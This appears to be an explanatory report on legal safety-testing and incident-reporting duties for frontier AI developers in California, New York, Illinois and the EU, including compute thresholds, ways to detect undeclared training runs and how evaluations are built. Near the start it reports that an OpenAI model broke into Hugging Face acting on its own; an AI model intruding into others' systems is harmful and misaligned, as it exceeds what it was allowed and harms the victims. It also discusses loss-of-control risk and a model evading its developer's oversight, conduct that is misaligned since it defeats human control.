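# Safety testing and incident reporting duties for large AI training runs, and the enforcement of false safety attestations

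## What the duties are and where they came from

Safety duties for large AI training runs are legal obligations on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted broadly similar duties since 2024. A company must write down how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, follow what it wrote, disclose its test results, report serious safety incidents to a public authority, and be truthful about all of this.

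The difficulty is that the company that trains a model also chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. It gains from a good result, which lets it release the model on schedule and with fewer restrictions. An official who reads the report ordinarily cannot repeat the test. Officials also depend largely on the company for accounts of accidents. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI itself described the model as acting on its own. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company for more information.

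Legislators accepted this arrangement knowingly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind California's law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, and the technology changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be outdated, but waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. So the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The arrangement depends on that verification, which fails if an authority cannot tell a true report from a false one or if a company faces little consequence for a false report.

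### From training run to safety statement

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Large numbers of specialised chips process a body of data, often for months, and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Laws usually measure a run's size by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. The three state laws apply above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred million billion billion operations, and define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. A frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that California's law covers about five to eight companies.

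A developer can use a model internally, release it, or do both. Internal use is use by the company's own staff and software, for instance to write code or help build the next model. The statutes call release "deployment". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. The main public disclosure is due at release, so the public may hear nothing about a model that stays inside the company, even if it is just as capable.

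A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm, or whether the safeguards around it work. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers might give the model practical problems that a maker of biological weapons would have to solve, or a computer system to break into, and count how often it succeeds. The developer compares the score with a threshold it set in advance to decide what safeguards the model needs. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers put too little effort into drawing it out, a problem specialists call weak elicitation.

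The state laws address a narrow category of harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover a model that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition.

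A safety attestation is any statement, meant for a regulator or the public to rely on, that a test took place, that it gave a certain result, or that the company followed its protocol. This report uses the term for convenience; the statutes refer simply to statements. "We tested the final version of the model" is a safety attestation, and so is "the model scored below our threshold for biological risk". Either can be false while the other is true. For example, a company might falsely claim that it tested the final version but report an accurate score from an earlier, weaker one.

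### The four duties

The laws combine four obligations:

- to declare a large training run, or at least the company behind it, to an authority;
- to test models for catastrophic risk and follow a written protocol, the safety framework;
- to report critical safety incidents, the events that the law singles out as serious enough for the authorities to know about;
- to make no false or misleading statement about the other three.

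The duty to declare is the least developed in the United States. SB 53 does not require a company to announce that it has started a training run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closer, since it bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Act requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, but not its training runs, although the state office may require further information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a nearly identical register in its engrossed text, an official version from before final passage. Only the European Union requires notice of the model itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two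 weeks after a model reaches the legal threshold, or after the developer knows that it will.

Most of the legal text concerns testing and the safety framework. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. It must periodically send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of its models, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. The state laws specify which topics the framework must cover but leave the choice of tests and thresholds to the company. In effect, each company writes the standard that an enforcer will later hold it to, so a cautious company that promises much exposes itself to more liability than one that promises little.

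Incident reporting works differently because an unplanned event triggers it. It can also expose errors in the test results. If a model carries out a cyberattack unaided, for example, that casts doubt on an earlier report that it could not. But the developer will often be the first to know of an incident, and sometimes the only one, so this check also depends partly on the developer.

The last duty is to be truthful. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, and forbids a large frontier developer to make one about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. Without this rule, a company could formally meet many of its other duties by publishing a framework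 and a reassuring report on schedule, whatever its tests had found.

### From company promises to statutes

AI companies first took on these duties as voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged at the White House to have their models tested before release, in part by outside experts. Regulation had considerable support that year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models. In May 2024 leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had 20 signatories by CSIS's count and made written safety frameworks an industry norm. No authority could penalise a company that broke these promises.

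President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained the first compulsory rule. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply, to require companies to report to the federal government on the training of very large models, the protection of their weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the 10^26 threshold in the state laws mirrors the one that triggered reporting under the order.

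California had meanwhile considered a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed obligations on companies that supply computing power. Industry opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended basing policy on transparency. Wiener followed that advice in his second bill, SB 53. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used one.

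Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). According to the legislature, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings likewise judged that much of the law codifies what the large companies already claimed to do, and Anthropic endorsed the final bill. The law may therefore change safety practice little, but the legal change is considerable. A large frontier developer that abandons its framework now breaks the law, whereas in 2024 it would only have broken a promise.

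New York adopted nearly the same text after a longer process. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and she signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article with one based largely on California's definitions, so many earlier descriptions of the Act, including its fines, refer to provisions that no longer exist. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That power may matter more than the shared wording because the office can make the duties more specific without a new statute.

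Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It contains the country's first requirement for annual independent audits, a provision that California's legislators had dropped (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Registration and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws together a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else at once. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market.

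The European Union legislated before any of them. Its general AI statute, the AI Act, became law in mid-2024, and the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce that chapter a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. CSIS concluded that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Brookings observed that California goes further on publicity, since it requires developers to publish their frameworks, while European law requires developers to submit them to regulators.

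### The federal position

The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies on voluntary agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and evaluates their models before release. The programme began under President Biden, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute.

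In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration briefly considered going further. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process by which developers would prove future models safe before releasing them. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), is much milder. It instructs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, which the director of the National Security Agency can use to designate a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

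The 30 days end when selected partners get early access, and the public may get the model later. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model could be dangerous in biology without meeting the designation. The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) remarked that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

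On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia took part. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls over its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor assess them, and an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the companies' terms in part as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reported that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply.

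The accord asks for more than SB 53 does on outside audits. But its reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four measures calls for anything to be sent to a public authority. In that respect, federal policy is about where it was in July 2023, with promises made at the White House. The binding duties are those of the three states and the European Union.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Who receives reports | When it applies |
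|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 FLOP); heavier duties for large ones | Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
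| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties for those with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

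## Which training runs are covered, and how an undeclared one could be found

The duties depend on how much compute a training run uses, and the developer calculates that figure itself. If a company estimates that training a new model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the model falls below the threshold in the three state laws, and the company owes no transparency report when it releases the model. An official who doubts the figure needs another way to estimate it.

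### The legal line

SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks, so the law does not cover a system that only forecasts the weather, whatever its size. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task) or other material modification. New York copied this definition almost word for word. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the law firm Cooley points out that later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the first run did not.

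The $500 million revenue test, which counts a company together with any affiliates under common control, determines which duties a frontier developer has. A developer below the threshold must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A start-up with wealthy investors but no revenue could therefore train a very large model under the lighter rules. New York's original Act would have covered such a company because, as Cooley explains, it set thresholds for computing costs instead, at $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall. The amendment of March 2026 replaced that test with California's.

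The European Union has no revenue test. Its lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP comes from Article 51 of the AI Act, which presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects companies to estimate a large run's total compute before it begins, because they plan such runs and set aside chips in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then, and the notice must give the estimate to two significant digits and the method behind it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists.

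A developer may argue that its model, despite its size, does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards for this argument, because the Commission considers that a highly capable model still poses systemic risk even with safeguards. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway under Article 52, which also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. It can also fine the developer, up to a maximum that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

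### Counting the operations

For a large dense language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word), the guidelines give a simple approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To make a prediction, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. To work out how the weights should change, it needs about twice as many again. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore uses

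6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 4 percent below the American line. If the company then spends 10 percent more on reinforcement learning, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is covered. In Europe the same model would have passed the threshold about a tenth of the way through its data.

The guidelines offer a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The two methods use different records, so a regulator with both sets can check one estimate against the other. The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. SB 53 prescribes no method or margin. For the model above, a 30 percent margin runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, so an honest company could place it on either side of SB 53's threshold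 of 10^26 operations.

Much also depends on which computation belongs in the total. The guidelines are far more specific than the state laws:

| Computation | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| First training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which the new one learns | Not counted | Not mentioned |
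| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Safety evaluations | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The second row can involve large amounts of computation. If a company has a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. A Californian company could argue that none of it belongs to the "training run".

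### What a covered run looks like from outside

An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Reaching 10^26 operations in that time takes some 29,000 chips. A company could use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, finds economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. A nine-month run would still need nearly 11,000 chips.

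According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, built for Anthropic by Amazon at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At the same ratios, 29,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts and cost around $1.5 billion with their buildings. That is too much to assemble unnoticed in an office block, but it is only 4 percent of New Carlisle. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run at the legal threshold would have used 6 percent of them.

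A regulator might be looking for an undeclared data centre or for an undeclared training run inside a known one. Most of the available evidence helps with finding undeclared data centres, but with the companies that the state laws cover, a regulator is much more likely to face an undeclared run in a known data centre.

### Evidence from outside the data centre

The easiest evidence to obtain is the model's performance. When a developer discloses nothing about training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When tested on models whose compute was known, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it does not work for "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation on each answer. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. At that time it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5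 had used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but CSIS, using Epoch AI's tracking as of May 2026, counted the same model among only three above 10^26. An estimate this imprecise might justify asking for the developer's records, but it could not prove that a company had misreported a model near the threshold.

Chip sales show who could carry out a large run. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a register of large owners would be short. But it would miss smuggled chips. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, including buildings, that sum would pay for about 60,000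 chips, enough for two runs at the threshold. Even a complete register would show only who owns the chips, not how they are used, since the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions.

Satellite images can also reveal large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computers. It bases these figures on satellite images, cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would combine them with suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites. This is good evidence that a data centre exists, but it is harder to tell what runs inside, because steady high power use could also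 come from climate simulation or financial modelling, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

Finer measurements of power can better distinguish training from serving customers. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, which makes a facility's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces no such rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so a test for one fixed frequency can't follow it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs only two readings a second, and the regulator can clamp it to a cable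 outside the operator's control.

They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked: drastically varying the amount of work in each step. It concealed up to 73 percent of the five-minute windows, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. The detection results come from simulated power data, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

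A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of real measurements of the current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip used for AI. The detector learned what permitted work looks like from an initial recording and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held, a single monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms a year. A more serious weakness is that if an operator secretly trains during the initial recording, the detector treats training as normal and raises no alarm.

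Both detectors detect whether any training is happening, which would be useful under a treaty that banned training at certain sites. But OpenAI or Google would readily admit that they train models all the time, and a regulator would want to know how much computation went into each model.

### Evidence from inside it

Finding an undeclared training run requires someone to keep records. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows who the customer is, how many chips they used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier work confirming that providers already collect the core data a monitor would need. It also describes "know your customer" checks modelled on banking, in which the provider establishes who owns the customer and what the computing is for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme like this, the US government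 cannot know how China uses the computing power it can access.

None of the enacted laws puts this duty on compute providers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done so, and the European Parliament never seriously considered it, according to CSIS. A reporting duty on the five largest owners would cover most of the world's AI chips, but Google and Meta train their own models, so each is both provider and developer. A provider report from either company would add a second set of records kept by different staff, but those records would not be independent of the developer.

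In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part system for finding undeclared training runs using evidence from the chips themselves. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to prove which run produced those weights. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. An inspector would pick some chips, read their snapshots and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each snapshot. A snapshot that matches no declared run would reveal an undeclared one.

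Occasional snapshots are enough because a large run involves so many chips. If a company owns 500,000 chips, and 29,000 of them hold a snapshot from an undeclared run they took part in, an inspector who draws 50 chips at random has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 29,000. The chance is much lower if the company can keep those 29,000 chips out of the draw, which is why the proposal needs the third part. The second part, which was still a research problem when Shavit wrote, requires a proof that certain data and settings led to certain weights, without revealing the company's secrets to the inspector.

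Later research has looked for methods that depend less on new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its workloads and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a large run. Inspectors would test the register by rerunning parts of selected workloads in a data centre that both sides trust. The paper also suggests dividing chips into small groups, with connections between them too slow for the groups to train one model together. Kimpson and colleagues object that on-chip records and network taps both require trust in equipment that the operator controls, so they use an external power meter.

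A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. A company with 500,000 chips has 1.2 billion chip-hours in 100 days, so to rule out an undeclared run of that size, it would have to account for all but 6 percent of them, or all but 1.6 percent over a full year. That is demanding, but billing and scheduling systems track chip-hours for commercial reasons. Ordinary logs, with penalties for falsifying them and spot checks against power readings, look like the most practical basis for enforcement today. They are also the only evidence discussed here that could show whether a model took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP or 10 percent more.

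### Hard cases

Spreading a run over several sites does not change its legal status, because the definitions count the computation behind a model wherever it takes place, but it does make the run harder to detect. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each would draw about 4.5 megawatts per site, which is unremarkable, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies the growing success of such decentralised training as a problem for inspections. Training across sites is less efficient, but Transformer reports that most leading companies would need it anyway for their largest runs. The accounts would therefore have to cover the developer's use of all its suppliers.

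SB 53 is ambiguous about a run split between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company continues training it with another 5 × 10^25. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, since the count includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and neither company has used that much. On a literal reading, the model is covered but nobody is responsible for it. A court might instead credit the second company with the whole total, but then a firm that lightly fine-tuned someone else's very large model would also become a frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by normally treating a company that modifies another's model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. In this example it took 83 percent,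 so the second company would have to notify the Commission.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which lets a company transfer much of the larger model's ability. For example, a student with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens from a teacher with 2 trillion parameters, uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP in its own training. That is below both the American threshold and the European one for systemic risk. In Europe, that figure alone would trigger only the basic duties on documentation and copyright, which CSIS notes start at 10^23. The teacher uses about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate the tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. If the text is private, the Commission counts that computation too, though not the teacher's own training, and the student passes the threshold for systemic risk. The American state laws probably do not cover the student. New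 York's original Act expressly included distilled models, a clause that CSIS links to concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Legislators dropped the clause, and CSIS thinks they probably saw that it would miss small, powerful models produced by other techniques.

No threshold counts the computation a model uses after release. A model of modest size can solve much harder problems if it generates a long chain of reasoning or tries many solutions before it answers. The thresholds count only the reinforcement learning that teaches it to do this. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its capabilities. California's legislators considered having the attorney general report to them on dangerous developers below the threshold, but left this out of the final law. Covering those developers would still have required new legislation.

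SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated" training and "intends to use" enough computing power, so a company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer from the first day. If the run stops early, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the result is not a frontier model, and the company can release it without a transparency report. Evidence of intent would include budgets, chip reservations and training plans. In Europe, the developer should have notified the Commission before the run stopped, based on its own estimate of the computing power.

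### Whether compute is the right trigger

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before the model exists. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained, and a duty that began only after testing would come too late to govern the training. The Commission adds that training compute is fairly easy to estimate and reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Compute also requires chips and electricity, which outsiders can observe at least roughly.

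The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities, and GPT-5 supports that view. By an Epoch AI estimate that Transformer cites, it used less computation in its main training phase than GPT-4.5 did, because OpenAI had found more efficient ways to improve a model. Governor Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A fixed threshold can also cover more models over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and governments had urged it to.

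Defenders can reply that the threshold only decides who must run the tests, and that the tests then measure the danger. This is a fair answer for models above the threshold, some of which will turn out to be harmless, but no law requires anyone to test a dangerous model below it. The European Commission can address this by designating individual models or adjusting the threshold, neither of which requires a new statute. States would have to amend their laws.

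By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply and how simple the test is, and it must aim for definitions "that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The legislature then decides whether to change the definitions.

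These criteria conflict. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would track the risk more closely, but a company could not apply it before training, and the result would depend on the company's own tests. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts but is a poor indicator of danger. Compute meets the first two criteria but, for now, fails the third, because only the developer knows the exact figure. Requiring data-centre operators to record chip-hours by customer and keep the records for inspection would do much to meet the third criterion without changing the 10^26 threshold.

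## Safety tests and written protocols

Under SB 53, in AGORA's text of the law, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
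4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
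9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
10. managing the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Most of the legal force comes from the duty to comply with the framework, since describing an "approach" is not demanding in itself. If a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that test. If it promises only to consult outside laboratories where it sees fit, it still addresses the fifth subject, at least on a literal reading, but commits itself to almost nothing.

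SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. It would meet the deadline, but for three weeks anyone checking the release against the published framework would use the wrong threshold. The law does not settle whether the old version binds the company until the new one is published.

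Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that companies usually publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

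A separate duty covers models that the developer uses internally. Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A developer that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, so this duty, too, depends on what the developer promises in its framework.

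### One evaluation, step by step

The developer makes many of the decisions in a safety test. For example, a company might want to know whether its new model could break into a corporate computer network without human help.

A safety test starts with a threat, such as an attacker telling the model to enter a network, find the most valuable systems and disable them. The legal definition of catastrophic risk affects what the test should measure. A model that only answers a skilled hacker's questions falls outside the cyberattack category, which requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. For weapons, the definition excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A biology test therefore has to measure what the model adds to textbooks and search engines, for instance by giving the same task to one group of people with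 the model and another with only the internet.

The company's framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that can break into at least half of a set of test networks. This 50 percent threshold rests on the company's judgement of how success in a test relates to success in a real attack. Nobody can derive it from the statute's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The testers then build the test items, here 20 simulated networks. In each, the model has to get in, steal a password, move to a second machine and take control of it. The networks should resemble real ones, and they must be new to the model, which could otherwise repeat solutions from its training data. The score may overstate the danger if the networks have no active defenders, or understate it if the testers leave out tools an attacker would have.

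Elicitation can change the result more than any other step. The testers decide which tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many attempts it has, and whether they use a version trained to refuse harmful requests. Suppose that with one attempt per network it breaks into 4 of the 20, or 20 percent. If every network gave it the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

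1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts per network | Expected share of networks broken into |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 89% |

The model stays just below the company's threshold with three attempts but exceeds it with four. Real networks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would usually help less than this, but attackers can often make far more than four.

The score is also uncertain because 20 networks are a small sample. With four successes out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true single-attempt success rate is about 8 to 42 percent. The corresponding range for at least one success in three attempts is 22 to 80 percent. A careful developer would therefore build more networks or set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous.

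If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It might add a filter that blocks malicious requests and suspend the accounts that send them. If the filter stops 99 percent of such requests, someone who sends 100 independently worded versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The filter's value depends on how soon the company notices the attempts and closes the account, so the testers need to examine the filter and the monitoring together.

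Finally, managers decide whether to release the model. Under SB 53 the framework must describe how they take the assessments into account, but the law does not require a particular conclusion, and no state official can refuse the release because of a bad result. The public then reads a summary, in which a company that gave the model three attempts per network could accurately say that the model "scored below our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks." SB 53 does not expressly require the company to disclose the number of attempts.

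### What New York, Illinois and Europe add

New York's framework duty closely follows California's. One difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, is that New York requires a developer to reach a written agreement with the state office if it wants to submit internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Illinois also requires its agency to agree to the schedule, while California lets the developer set it alone.

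New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to require developers to report how many attempts a model had or which version they tested. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but the amended text leaves most details of testing to the developers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois requires the summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, to make claims about a model easier to verify. An analyst could use these summaries to compare one developer's models over time. Comparisons between developers would still be misleading if one company allowed its model three attempts at a test and another allowed ten.

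The EU's voluntary Code of Practice regulates more of the testing itself. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The American definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harmful manipulation.

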